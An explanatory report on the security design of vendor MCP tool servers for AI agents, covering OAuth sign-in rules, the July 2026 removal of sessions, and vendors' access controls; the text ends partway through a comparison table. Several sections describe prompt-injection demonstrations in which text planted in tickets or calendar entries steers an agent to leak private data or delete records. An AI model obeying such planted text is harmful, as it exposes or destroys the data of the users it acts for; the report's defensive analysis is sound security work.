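# Security design and incident record of vendor tool servers for AI agents

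## What is a vendor tool server, and what can go wrong with one?

A vendor tool server is software that a company publishes or runs so that AI agents can use its product. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions for other software to carry out. Companies with such servers include Supabase (database hosting), GitHub (code hosting), and HubSpot and Atlassian (business software). A support manager can ask an agent connected to a vendor's server to summarize the week's complaints, and the agent will fetch the tickets itself. Depending on the server and its permissions, the agent may also be able to answer, edit or delete the tickets.

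Most of these servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for how AI applications discover and call outside tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. About a year later, the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that no single vendor controls. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, counted more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from just over 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated build systems fetch the same kit repeatedly, but actual calls have also risen steeply. ChatGPT users' tool calls in August 2026 ran at 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

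### One request from start to finish

Suppose the support manager asks an AI application to summarise this week's open tickets. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the application is called the host. It holds the conversation, passes text to and from the language model, and controls which outside connections exist. For each connection, the host runs a client, a component that deals with exactly one server, so a host connected to a ticket system, a code repository and a calendar runs three clients. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for the boundaries between clients. A server should receive only the information it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

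What a server offers is a set of tools. A tool is one named operation, such as listing tickets or adding a reply, with a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs it takes. The request then runs like this:

1. The client asks the vendor's server which tools are available, and the server returns a list. The list may depend on the caller's permissions.
2. The host gives the model that list along with the manager's request.
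3. The model outputs the name of a tool and the values to fill in. It has no connection of its own to the ticket system.
4. The client sends the call to the server, which runs the operation on the vendor's systems and returns the result.
5. The host adds the result, here the text of the tickets, to the model's context, meaning the text from which the model produces its next output.

The model may now write the summary or pick another tool. If it picks another tool, the last three steps repeat, perhaps dozens of times in a long task. In the protocol version that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released in July, no session connects one request to the next. If a server needs the user's confirmation partway through a call, it returns a request for confirmation, and the client repeats the original call with the user's answer attached.

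This sequence does not require the host to ask the manager before each call. The Model Context Protocol specification's page *Tools* (2026) says that a human "should" always be able to refuse a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a strong recommendation, not a requirement.

Permissions are harder to trace through this system than data. The manager has an account with certain rights in the ticket system. To connect the server, the manager approves an access token, a string that proves a granted permission and usually lets whoever holds it act with that permission. The model has no rights of its own; its tool calls take effect because the client attaches the manager's token to them. The vendor's server may act with exactly the rights in that token, or it may reach the data through a credential with more rights. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes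 a test set-up in which the agent worked through a database role that bypasses the rules about who may see which rows. Members of the public write the tickets, and although their only right in the system may be to file one, their text enters the model's context alongside the manager's.

The risks also depend on where the server runs. A local server runs on the user's machine. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* tells client developers to warn users that a local server has the same privileges as the client. Those privileges can give it access to the user's files as well as the vendor's service. A remote server runs on the vendor's machines, and the client connects to it over the internet. One remote server typically handles many customer organisations, or tenants, so a single fault can affect all of them. The vendor can also repair it for all of them at once, whereas a repair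 to a local server helps only the people who install the new version.

### Text written by strangers

PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training page for security testers, describes a tool server as a web API, an ordinary programming interface that accepts requests from any software able to send them. The difference is that an AI agent makes the requests. In a conventional integration, a programmer decides the steps in advance, such as fetching tickets, counting them and storing the totals, and the program follows those steps whatever a customer writes in a ticket. An agent chooses its next step after reading the tickets, so a stranger's words can change which tool the model picks and what values go into the call.

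In prompt injection, an attacker exploits that opening by putting text in data that a model will read, and the model follows the text as if it were an instruction from the user. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls coining the term by analogy with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He distinguishes prompt injection, whose victim is the user, from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to talk a model into misbehaving. He argues that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as a matter of embarrassing chatbot answers.

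*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that the analogy between the two attacks is imperfect and that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so programmers can write code that keeps the two apart, and where they do, the attack stops working. A language model processes both as a single run of tokens (fragments of text) and predicts the next one. Developers can train the model to prioritise the user's instructions, or mark text from outside sources, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed, because the model still has no built-in boundary between commands and data.

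A closer precedent is the confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into misusing its own. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there let users name a file to receive debugging output. It also had permission to write in a system directory that held the company's billing records. When a user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it could not keep the user's permissions separate from its own. Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023) quote Hardy's diagnosis that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", and then reject two obvious fixes. Blocking writes to the whole directory would stop users who have good reason to write there, and blocking writes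 only to the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed.

The agent with the tickets is in much the same position: a stranger supplies the text and the manager's token supplies the power. Blocklists of suspicious phrases fail for a similar reason to the compiler patches, since an attacker can reword an instruction without limit. But Hardy's compiler was repairable, and David C thinks the model is not, describing it as an "inherently confusable deputy". The practical advice that follows is to assume the deception will sometimes work and to judge a system by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. (MCP's own security guidance uses "confused deputy" more narrowly. There it means a fault in servers that stand between clients and another company's service, where consent that a user gave for one client can end up covering another that the user never approved.)

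The usual test for the risk of data theft is Willison's lethal trifecta, the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instruction to collect private data and send it to them. A single support desk product may supply all three, because the customer records are private, the tickets come from outside, and the person who filed a ticket can read the reply. In 2025, researchers showed that GitHub's server could supply all three by itself (Willison, *GitHub MCP Exploited*), and the same was shown of Supabase's server within weeks.

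More often, the user assembles the combination without noticing, by connecting several servers that each look harmless. The Model Context Protocol project's blog (2026) cites a case in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine. The post concludes that risk belongs to the session as a whole. That seems hard to dispute, and if so, no vendor can vouch for the safety of its own server, because another server may supply the missing part of the trifecta. Sabotage requires even less than theft, because an agent that reads strangers' text and can delete records can do damage without a way to send data out.

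### Three sources of failure

In the cases above, the agent is deceived while the server works as designed. The server receives a well-formed call with a valid token and returns what the token allows. It can't reliably distinguish a call prompted by the manager from one prompted by a ticket, because MCP deliberately withholds the conversation from it, which also protects the user's privacy. There may be no faulty code to correct, so the vendor's options are to limit what a token can access, ask for confirmation, or block the route by which data leaves. Willison notes that vendors of finished AI products have usually blocked the route, and that this stops helping once users combine tools themselves.

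Sometimes the server's own code has a flaw that an attacker can exploit by sending requests straight to the server, bypassing the model. PortSwigger gives the example of a server that omits a tool from the list it shows some users but still runs the tool when one of them calls it. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to check their inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean their outputs, but a programmer can still forget one of these. The repair is familiar and involves correcting the code, then finding out whether anyone used the flaw.

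Finally, the server may not be what the customer thinks it is. Someone other than the vendor may have published it under a similar name, or its contents may have changed since the customer approved it. MCP lets a server attach hints to its tools, for instance that a tool only reads data, and clients can use such a hint to skip a confirmation. The protocol does not verify these hints. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, a server can label a tool read-only and delete files with it anyway, so clients must distrust the hints unless they have grounds to trust the server.

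That trust now extends beyond tools. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced on 24 November that servers can also send Claude "skills", which are packaged guidance for multi-step work. The feature is in public beta. Skills update with the server, so users don't have to install them separately. This is convenient, but a customer who approved a server in November may be relying in January on instructions that its operator wrote after the approval. A model that follows those instructions is using the feature as intended, so the customer's security depends on who controls the server.

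### Demonstration, vulnerability, exposure, breach

Four terms describe how far a failure went. A demonstration is an attack that researchers carry out on a test set-up. A vulnerability is a flaw in code, whether or not anyone has exploited it. An exposure means that the wrong people could reach data. It doesn't require an attacker, because a software fault can show one tenant's records to another who wasn't looking for them. A breach means that an attacker gained access. More than one term can apply to the same case, as when a vulnerability leads to an exposure, but none of them implies the next.

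Published accounts blur the distinction between real incidents and attacks that researchers demonstrated or imagined. Bastion's *MCP Security Best Practices*, a security vendor's guide, claims that "real-world exploits already exist" and cites as proof an attack on WhatsApp data that the research firm Invariant Labs demonstrated in 2025. The headline of Willison's Supabase post could easily be mistaken for news of a leak, though the post makes clear that researchers had imagined the scenario.

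Mislabeling incidents can make the problem look larger or smaller than it is. Readers who mistake demonstrations for breaches will think that research papers describe real thefts. When they later learn that the famous cases were staged, they may dismiss the whole problem, even though a demonstration against a correctly working server can reveal a weakness shared by every customer with the same configuration. Mislabeling also leads customers to respond in the wrong way. A customer who thinks a prompt-injection demonstration has revealed a coding flaw will wait for a patch, when the useful step may be to reduce the agent's permissions right away. After an exposure, finding out whether anyone took the data usually requires the vendor's access logs, which outsiders seldom see.

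## How does an agent get permission to use a vendor's service?

To read tickets, the support manager's agent must include proof of permission in its calls. Vendors commonly provide this proof through a key or a sign-in. To use a key, the manager creates a long string on the vendor's settings page and pastes it into the AI application's configuration file. To sign in, the manager clicks a connect button, logs in on the vendor's website and approves a request. The application then receives an access token that the manager never sees. The sign-in follows OAuth, a family of standards that lets one application act on a user's account in another without learning the user's password.

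An API key is easy to set up, and almost any program can use one. But a long-lived key works until somebody revokes it, anyone who copies the configuration file containing it can use it, and the vendor may be unable to tell which application is calling. An OAuth token can expire quickly, allow only certain actions and specify the one server it is for, but none of these limits is automatic. A token with every permission and a distant expiry date is not much better than a key.

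*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found both arrangements in wide use. It notes that keys often serve single users or manual set-ups, but that they offer no standard way for many users to log in and link their accounts from different clients. Under the MCP specification, local servers should skip the OAuth flow and take stored credentials from the environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts.

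### The sign-in, step by step

Besides the client and the vendor's tool server, the sign-in involves an authorization server, which logs users in and issues tokens. The vendor may run it or leave the job to a separate identity company. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current sequence:

1. The client calls the tool server without a token. The server refuses and points to a short document that names its authorization server. The client then looks up where that authorization server handles sign-ins and issues tokens. This is discovery.
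2. The client needs an identity that the authorization server recognises. It may have registered in advance, or it may give the web address of a document describing itself, which the authorization server fetches and checks. An older method, Dynamic Client Registration, lets the client sign itself up on the spot.
3. The client opens the manager's browser at the authorization server. The request names the tool server and usually the scopes that the client wants, a scope being a named limit on what a token allows. The manager logs in and consents.
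4. The browser returns to the client with a one-time code, which the client exchanges for an access token. To complete the exchange, the client must also present a secret that it generated before the sign-in began. This safeguard, called PKCE, makes an intercepted code useless to a thief who lacks the secret.
5. The client attaches the token to every request. The tool server checks each time that the token is valid and meant for it.

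If the manager approved only reading and later asks the agent to answer a ticket, the server can refuse the call and name the missing scope. The client then sends the manager back to approve it. A client can therefore start with few permissions, but if the server's first refusal names no scopes, the client requests every scope the server advertises. Model Context Protocol's security guidance justifies this default by saying that a general-purpose client can't determine which scopes it needs, so the user and the authorization server should decide. This relies heavily on a consent screen, and the same guidance warns that users decline requests for excessive scopes. How much access the agent gets depends largely on which scopes the vendor defines and advertises.

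### Tokens for one server only

Audience binding means that a server accepts only tokens issued for it. Suppose one identity company issues tokens for both the ticket system and a survey tool that the manager once tried. The survey tool's server receives the manager's token with every call. If the server's operator is dishonest, or its logs leak, someone could try the same token on the ticket system. With audience binding, the token lists the survey tool as its intended recipient, so the ticket server rejects it.

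A tool server must verify that each token was meant for it, and it relies on the authorization server to record the intended recipient. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to name the target server in their requests even if the authorization server doesn't support this. If a token names no recipient, the tool server must find another way to verify that the token was meant for it.

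MCP forbids token passthrough, in which a server takes whatever token a client sends and forwards it to another service. Suppose the ticket server also fetches invoices from a billing company. If it passed tokens through, someone with a stolen billing token could extract invoices through the ticket server, and investigators reading the billing company's logs could trace the requests to the wrong source. The ticket server must therefore reject tokens that weren't issued for it, and must use a separate token from the billing company's authorization server for its own requests.

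### What each revision required

MCP's first version, from November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. Every revision since March 2025 has included OAuth rules but made authorization optional. Servers reached over the web "should" follow the rules. OAuth 2.1 is mandatory only for implementations that choose to support authorization, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as mandatory for web-based authentication flows from March 2025. The requirements below also apply only to implementations that support authorization.

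| Revision | Became required | Stayed recommended or optional |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1, PKCE for all clients, a token on every request | Dynamic Client Registration, limited token lifetimes |
| June 2025 | Servers identify their authorization server and check each token's audience; clients name the target server; no token passthrough | Dynamic Client Registration, short-lived tokens |
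| November 2025 | Clients refuse authorization servers that don't advertise PKCE | Self-describing documents as the preferred form of registration, requests for extra scopes as needed |
| July 2026 | Clients check the issuer's name when a response includes it, and keep credentials for different authorization servers apart | Issuers include their name; Dynamic Client Registration remains available but deprecated |

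The largest step for token safety came in June 2025. The March specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) required servers to validate tokens but did not state that a token had to be meant for the server receiving it. The June specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) added that check and banned token passthrough. According to the June changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025), clients also had to name the target server so that malicious servers could not obtain access tokens.

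The November changes dealt more with discovery and registration than with tokens. For instance, they let a server refuse a request without pointing to the discovery document, because clients could look for it at a standard address (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2025).

The July 2026 check on issuers addresses the mix-up attack. An AI client may deal with dozens of authorization servers, and an attacker who controls one of them can try to make the client send it a code that a legitimate one issued. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the client sends the attacker its PKCE secret along with the code. Under the July rules, the client records which authorization server should respond and compares that with the name in the response. But authorization servers only "should" include their names, so the client still proceeds if the name is missing and the server never advertised that it would include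 it. MCP's maintainers expect to close this gap in a later revision.

The July revision still lets a server omit authorization entirely, so *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) goes too far in calling its fixes "non-negotiable requirements".

### Why the July 2026 revision removed sessions

The July revision also changed how a server keeps track of work that spans several calls. Previously, a client and server began with a handshake to agree on a protocol version and the features each supported. The server could then issue a session ID, which the client repeated on later requests. The handshake was required, but the session ID was optional for the server (Vaswani, 2026, *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*). A server could use the session to store work in progress, such as a half-filled shopping basket.

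The Model Context Protocol no longer has a handshake or a session, according to its changelog (2026). Each request now includes the protocol version and a list of client features, and it still carries any access token. A server that needs to keep information between calls creates a state handle, which is an identifier such as a basket number. The server returns the handle in a tool's result, and the model supplies it as an ordinary input in later calls.

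One reason for the change was to make the service easier to run on many machines. Previously, a vendor had to send each client back to the machine that held its session or give all the machines a shared store of sessions. Now any machine can answer any request, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's account of the release candidate.

Peter Alexander had a more basic objection to sessions, which was that nobody could say what a session was. His proposal to drop them, *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (2026), reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications opened one at launch and kept it until they closed. A basket stored in the session would therefore disappear in ChatGPT before the agent could add a second item, while in a desktop application it could appear in every conversation in the window.

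A session also provided only one of each resource, such as a basket or a browser. In Alexander's example, several agents shopping together need to share a basket, but each needs its own web browser. If they share a session, they interfere with each other's browsing, but if they use separate sessions, they can't share the basket. Handles let them share the basket while using separate browsers. Handles were also already familiar, since agents were passing GitHub pull request numbers and Notion page IDs from one call to the next.

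Removing sessions also lets clients reuse a server's list of tools. Under the old rules, the list could change from session to session, so an application that started many agents had to fetch it again for each agent.

Few servers relied on session IDs in their application code. Alexander cites an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source servers, in which a language model classified the code. The survey found no application-level reference to session IDs in 90% of them. Another 2.5% stored application data under a session ID, and 0.5% tied authentication data to one.

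Supabase's server already ran without sessions, which made it hard to ask the user a question partway through a call. Inian Parameshwaran, the company's head of product, says in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement that the new request format will let Supabase's tools ask for confirmation before running a query that would delete data.

### Does each server now have more to check?

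Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the MCP revision moves enforcement from the protocol to each company's own systems and developers. A handle is a string in the conversation, so planted text might expose it, and Kale says a handle obtained this way is a valid credential.

This is wrong for a server that requires authorization and follows the rules. MCP has required a token on every request since March 2025, even within a session, so a session ID was never supposed to replace a login. The security guidance now also states that servers must not treat possession of a handle as authentication. A stranger who copies the manager's basket number still has to present a token, and it won't be the manager's. Kale is right about servers without authentication, where the handle is the only thing to check. For those, Alexander recommends long random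 handles that expire.

Sessions did not reliably provide the protection that Kale thinks has gone. Alexander describes a vulnerability in MCP's Python library, whose session manager looked up sessions by ID without checking that the caller had started the session. Any other logged-in user with a leaked ID could take over that session. The recommended defence has hardly changed. Descope, which sells login software, compared the two versions of the guidance and found that the old advice was to store session data under the user's ID together with the session ID. The new advice is the same, but with handles instead of session IDs.

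Kale's broader point is better supported. The firm rule covers authentication, which establishes who is calling. A server can identify every caller correctly and still let one customer open another's basket if it doesn't check who owns it. The guidance says only that servers "should" tie each handle to a user, and Alexander's proposal labels its advice on handles non-normative, so a server can ignore it and still comply with the protocol.

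This kind of mistake is also harder to fix centrally. MCP has no special format for handles, so libraries and company network filters can't distinguish a basket number from any other input. Correcting the session manager in a library could protect every server that used the library, but programmers have to add ownership checks to their own tools. Descope similarly observes that session IDs were part of the protocol, where implementers were already looking for security problems, while a handle looks like ordinary business data.

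Even a perfect ownership check doesn't address one of Kale's worries. Planted text can still deceive the manager's own agent, whose calls pass the check because they carry the right token and handle.

### Servers that authorise once and serve whoever calls

Some servers don't tie permission to the caller. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion. In one of its examples, a server logs in to Slack with a powerful token when it starts, then runs tool calls for anyone who can reach it. The caller needs no Slack account. Slack can't distinguish these requests from legitimate use because they are valid and come from an approved server.

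The researchers collected 6,137 open-source servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. They built a program that traces the code from the start of a tool call to sensitive operations, such as reading files or executing commands, and looks for an authorization check along the way. If a check's effect was unclear, the program ran the server and tested whether calls succeeded. In the researchers' evaluation, the program detected 92% of cases of authorization in Python and 90% in the other two languages, with false positive rates below 5%.

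The program flagged 2,846 servers, or 46.4%. That number needs some unpacking, because it covers much more than caller identity confusion in the narrow sense. The paper's breakdown lists 1,279 servers with no authorization check at all. Another 242 check once and reuse the result, which is the Slack pattern. A further 1,639 do check while running, but rely on stored state or apply the checks inconsistently, and some unknown share of these may also confuse their callers. (The groups add up to more than 2,846, so some servers must be in more than one.)

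The denominator is uncertain too. The breakdown lists 2,554 secure servers, which brings the total with the flagged ones to 5,400. The other 737 of the original 6,137 have neither label, and excluding them would raise the flagged share to 53%.

A flagged server is not necessarily open to attack. The researchers assume an attacker who can send it calls over a network, but their sample includes local servers that may accept calls only from the application that launched them. A local server that reads one credential at startup is doing what MCP recommends, and with a single caller, it cannot mistake one caller for another. The sample also provides little evidence about the large vendors' hosted services, since 5,246 of the projects had 50 or fewer stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity.

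Researchers separately checked 87 MCP-related projects with over 1,000 stars each and found that eight had authentication vulnerabilities that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. Two of these already had public vulnerability identifiers when the researchers reported them, and the developers of at least one other project have released a fix.

Huang and colleagues blame the way developers implement authorization, not the MCP specification. They proposed fixing this by creating a session during the opening handshake and tying the token and the caller to it. Four months later, the July revision of the specification removed both the handshake and the session. A server on the new version has to keep callers separate by checking the token on every call. If it uses one Slack credential for all its users, it must also determine what each user may do before it contacts Slack,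 because Slack can identify only the server.

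## How do vendors limit what an agent can reach?

A vendor's server uses a token to identify whose agent is calling. How much that agent can reach depends on the vendor's design and on which settings the customer has changed. Suppose the support manager's company keeps its tickets in a Supabase database, its code on GitHub and its project plans in Asana. All three vendors let the company narrow the agent's access, but each does so in a different place: the server's web address for Supabase, the token for GitHub, and an administrator's console for Asana.

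### Which data the connection covers

A Supabase customer may have several projects, each with its own database. To connect an agent, the customer logs in, picks an organisation, and can add one project's ID to the server's web address to limit the agent to that project. Without the ID, the agent can reach every project in the organisation or every project in the account (Supabase describes it both ways in its instructions). An agent that a developer connected for a test project could then also query the live customer database. Adding the ID also removes the account tools, which let an agent list, create, pause and restore projects.

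The project ID narrows the connection, but the permission behind it can still be broad. When an AI application needs an OAuth app that the customer creates by hand, Supabase tells the customer to grant write access to every available scope, because its server doesn't support finer scopes yet. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) had listed finer token permissions among the company's planned improvements.

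GitHub uses the access token to limit what an agent can reach. Its older "classic" tokens have broad scopes. In the tool list that GitHub (2026) published in June, viewing a repository's automated workflows and starting one both require the `repo` scope, so a customer can't use that scope to allow the first and forbid the second. Newer "fine-grained" tokens can cover chosen repositories and specific permissions, which lets a customer confine an agent to a single repository. GitHub advises customers to grant the minimum scopes and to use separate tokens for separate projects. It repeated the advice about minimal permissions in August 2025, when it began scanning tool calls for leaked passwords and keys, because the scan, as its announcement acknowledged, wouldn't stop leaks of other data.

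Customers of Snowflake, a cloud data warehouse vendor, have no Snowflake tool server until someone creates one and lists the tools it offers. Permission to use the server doesn't include permission to use those tools. An administrator must grant each tool separately to a role, which is a named set of permissions that a user takes on. According to Snowflake, replacing a server's configuration also deletes all its grants, so an administrator who forgets this will lock users out rather than give too many people access.

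Business software vendors mostly base an agent's access on what the user can already see. When the support manager signs in to Asana, Atlassian or Notion, the agent can reach the manager's material there. Asana also lets the developer of an AI application, but not the manager, restrict it to named workspaces (Asana).

An agent connected to Notion's server can also reach data outside Notion. A user may have linked Slack, Google Drive or an email account so that Notion can search them. Notion warns that when the agent opens one of those search results, the server can return the full Slack thread, file or email. The server returns only what the user's own connection to that app can access.

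Atlassian, which makes the issue tracker Jira and the wiki Confluence, lets administrators give an agent less access than its user has. They can block agents from reading a whole organisation, one site, particular content or anything with a certain confidentiality label. A person with permission to read a blocked Jira issue can still open it in the browser, but the agent is told that the issue doesn't exist or is off limits. Atlassian notes that agents may still be able to list and create Confluence spaces, and that the policy doesn't apply to connections that use an API token. The policy requires Atlassian Guard, a paid security add-on.

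An agent that inherits a manager's permissions can read salary discussions in Confluence, even if it only needs to summarise complaints. Atlassian's limit can withhold those pages from the agent while leaving them open to the manager, who may need them. The other business vendors' documentation describes no equally fine-grained control.

### Which tools the model can choose

A vendor can also limit what an agent does by offering it fewer tools. Supabase sorts its tools into eight feature groups: account management, documentation, database, debugging, development, server-side functions, storage and branching (making copies of a database for development). The customer chooses groups by listing them in the server's address. If they list none, the agent gets every group except storage.

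GitHub groups its tools into about twenty "toolsets". An early version of its instructions described them all as on by default (GitHub). By October 2025, GitHub (2025) listed only five as defaults, covering repositories, issues, pull requests (proposed code changes), users, and information about the current user. Customers can add toolsets, pick individual tools, or turn on everything with a single word. GitHub's documentation site lists only three of the five defaults (GitHub), so customers who want to know which tools an agent has should check the server's own list.

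Vendors also offered fewer tools to make their products work better, which may have mattered more to them than security. Every tool description takes up room in the model's context, and a model with a long list is more likely to pick the wrong tool. GitHub (2026) reported in January that merging its project-management tools had saved about 23,000 tokens, half of what they had used. Supabase gives "to reduce tool count" as its reason for leaving storage off. In these cases, the improvement to the product must have made the safer default easier to ship.

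Hiding a tool is a weaker protection than refusing the call, because a server may still run a hidden tool, as in PortSwigger's example. GitHub's server handles each type of token differently. With a classic token, it checks the token's scopes at startup and hides the tools that need more. With a fine-grained token, it shows every tool and relies on GitHub's API to reject calls the token doesn't cover. With an OAuth sign-in, it asks the user for an extra scope when a call needs one. A model using a fine-grained token may therefore see the longest list of tools but be allowed to do the least.

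What each tool can do matters more than the number of tools. A Supabase customer can shorten the list considerably by enabling only the database and documentation groups, but the database group includes a tool that runs any SQL command, so the agent can still read any table that its database role allows. Snowflake offers a similar tool and advises customers to leave it out unless a client needs it. It recommends instead exposing a Snowflake agent that the customer has set up with particular searches, views and functions. The outside agent then sends a question and gets an answer without choosing the tables.

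A Snowflake server can offer tools that its administrator didn't list individually. If the server offers at least one Snowflake agent, Snowflake adds three tools for checking, fetching and cancelling that agent's work. These don't appear when an administrator asks Snowflake to describe the server, although the company says they obey the same access rules. Another option offers every agent that the caller's role can use, up to 50. A new agent then appears to users as soon as someone grants them access to it, without any edit to the server.

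Atlassian's permissions page has a comparable setting, where an administrator can allow reading, writing or searching for all apps together or for each one separately. By default, Atlassian extends each approval to any new permission of the same kind that it adds later, without manual review, so approving "write" may end up covering tools that did not exist at the time. Administrators can turn off this default.

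### Whose rights the server uses

Supabase's limits become harder to follow when identity is involved, because the database has its own access rules. Row-level security rules determine which rows a user may see. For example, a rule can let each customer see only the support tickets they filed. Supabase runs on the open-source database Postgres, which applies these rules according to the role that runs the query and exempts some roles.

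The agent in the 2025 Supabase demonstration had a role called `service_role`, and Willison wrote that it "bypasses" the row-level security rules. Supabase objected to that word in a September 2025 post, maintaining that MCP does not "bypass" row-level security and that the rules "remain fully enforced". It added that a server may run with higher privilege, as it had in this case. The two accounts are compatible, because the rules stayed on but didn't apply to `service_role`. Even a customer who has written a rule for every table gets no protection from those rules against an agent with such a role.

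Supabase now tells customers that the server acts with their "developer permissions" and that they shouldn't offer it to their own customers or end users. It publishes a separate server for those users, which connects them through the app's ordinary programming interface. The September post presented this as a way to use existing permissions and row-level security. A company building a support chatbot on Supabase would want the separate server, since the developer server could expose every customer's tickets to anyone using the chatbot.

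Snowflake runs every request as a signed-in user, under that user's role. It lets an AI application request a particular role during sign-in, but some applications, including Claude, can't specify one. Snowflake then uses the person's default role. If a database administrator's default role allows almost anything, the administrator's agent can do almost anything too. Snowflake suggests changing the person's default role to a narrow one, restricting the sign-in to a list of allowed roles, or creating separate servers with dedicated roles. The drawback of changing the default role is that the change also applies when that person logs in to do other work.

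The consent screen may not help the user notice any of this. Snowflake's "secondary roles" can add to the permissions of a user's main role, and Snowflake recommends turning them off for MCP. Even when they are off, a Claude user may see all secondary roles listed as on. Snowflake says the label is cosmetic and that it enforces the administrator's setting regardless.

Snowflake also made sign-in through a customer's own identity provider generally available in July 2026. If an administrator later disables that link, the server rejects OAuth calls and does not fall back to Snowflake's own sign-in, according to Snowflake's *External OAuth and configurable scopes for MCP servers* (2026). With the default sign-in, a single set-up can issue tokens that work on several MCP servers in the same account, so how much a token can do depends on its role rather than on the choice of server.

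Atlassian lets organisations connect automated tools with an API token instead of a personal sign-in. The calls may then run under a shared service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Atlassian warns that its audit log may show only that account, not the people using the outside tool. If ten support staff share a bot and one of them has it delete a project, the log may not show who gave the instruction.

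A shared account can have limited permissions. Exasol, another database company, shows customers how to give the agent a database user that can only read one set of tables (*Security and guardrails*). For an agent that answers one kind of question, this may be safer than signing in as a senior employee, even though the agent's activity is no longer linked to an individual.

The riskiest setup is a shared server with a strong credential of its own. In January 2026, GitHub announced a planned mode that would let a company run one copy of the GitHub server for its staff, with each request carrying that user's token. If a request arrived without a token, the server would fall back to one stored on it. This could recreate the caller identity confusion that Huang and colleagues described, because someone who sent no token would act with the stored one. A company can avoid the problem by not storing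 a token on the server.

### What an administrator can allow, block and log

So far the support manager, or a developer, has made most of the choices. Vendors also give administrators some say over what employees connect.

The second version of Asana's server lets an administrator allow or block each AI application separately, for example permitting Claude and blocking a less familiar application (Asana). A block covers members and guests in that organisation, but doesn't stop them from using the same application with another organisation's Asana. The first version, a beta, appeared in the console as a single app called "Asana MCP", so blocking it cut off every AI application at once.

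By default, Asana's console lets employees connect any app that the administrator hasn't blocked, so an administrator has to know about an app before blocking it. In approval mode, employees can connect only apps on an approved list, and anyone who tries another sees a button for requesting approval. According to Asana's *App management and integrations*, these controls are available only to super admins on the Enterprise+ and Legacy Enterprise plans. Other customers have to ask Asana Support to restrict access for them.

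Administrators can export a list of who used each app, how often in the past 90 days, and when they last did. The list can help them find a forgotten connection, but it doesn't show what an agent read. Administrators also use the same console to control personal access tokens, which employees use in scripts they write themselves. A token can reach whatever its creator can and lasts ten years by default, though an administrator can shorten that to 30, 60 or 90 days.

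Atlassian checks the web domain of the AI application. By default it admits a list of partner domains, including those of ChatGPT and Claude, and some entries cover every subdomain of a company, such as Databricks (Atlassian). To remove a single company, an administrator has to block the whole list and then add back the domains they trust (Atlassian). The list also includes the addresses that a computer uses for itself. Desktop applications need these addresses, but they do little to identify which application is making the request.

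The domain list and the policies that hide content from agents don't apply to API tokens, though restrictions on internet addresses and external Atlassian sites do (Atlassian). An administrator can turn API tokens off, but Atlassian's *Authentication and authorization* notes that some tools, including those for Jira Service Management and Bitbucket, are available only through an API token. Jira Service Management is Atlassian's support desk product, so the support manager's company may have to choose between the tools it wants and some of these controls.

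Atlassian logs every tool call on every plan, recording the tool's name, the action and the account that made the call. Exasol's server keeps no audit log of its own.

Notion lets workspace owners manage which AI applications have access, but limiting what members can connect requires the Enterprise plan. On that plan, a company can also approve connections centrally through Okta, an employee sign-in service. Members then see no Notion consent screen, and their agents get the same access they have. If the company removes someone in Okta, an active connection can continue for up to eight hours unless an administrator also disconnects the person in Notion (Notion). Central approval through Okta currently works only with Claude.

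GitHub's administrator controls apply in the AI application that connects to a server. An organisation can decide whether its developers may run MCP servers in Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, and restrict them to an approved list (GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company*). In August 2026, GitHub announced allow and deny lists that block a server if the lists' configuration is malformed or can't be verified. A server's display name doesn't count as a security control because users can change it. The Copilot app, Copilot's command-line tool and the code editor VS Code enforce the lists (GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings*, 2026). The lists don't apply when a developer connects a different AI application to a server.

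### The settings side by side

The table covers seven vendors as their documentation stood in late 2026. "Unknown" means the documentation consulted doesn't settle the point. Neon, the only vendor not yet described, hosts Postgres databases. Its sign-in screen has a "Full access" box that the user must untick to get read-only mode (Neon).

| Vendor | Identity used | Narrowest available scope | Default setting | Administrator controls |
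|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supabase | The developer's permissions, sometimes with a database role exempt from row-level security | One project and chosen feature groups | All projects if the address names none; every group except storage | Unknown |
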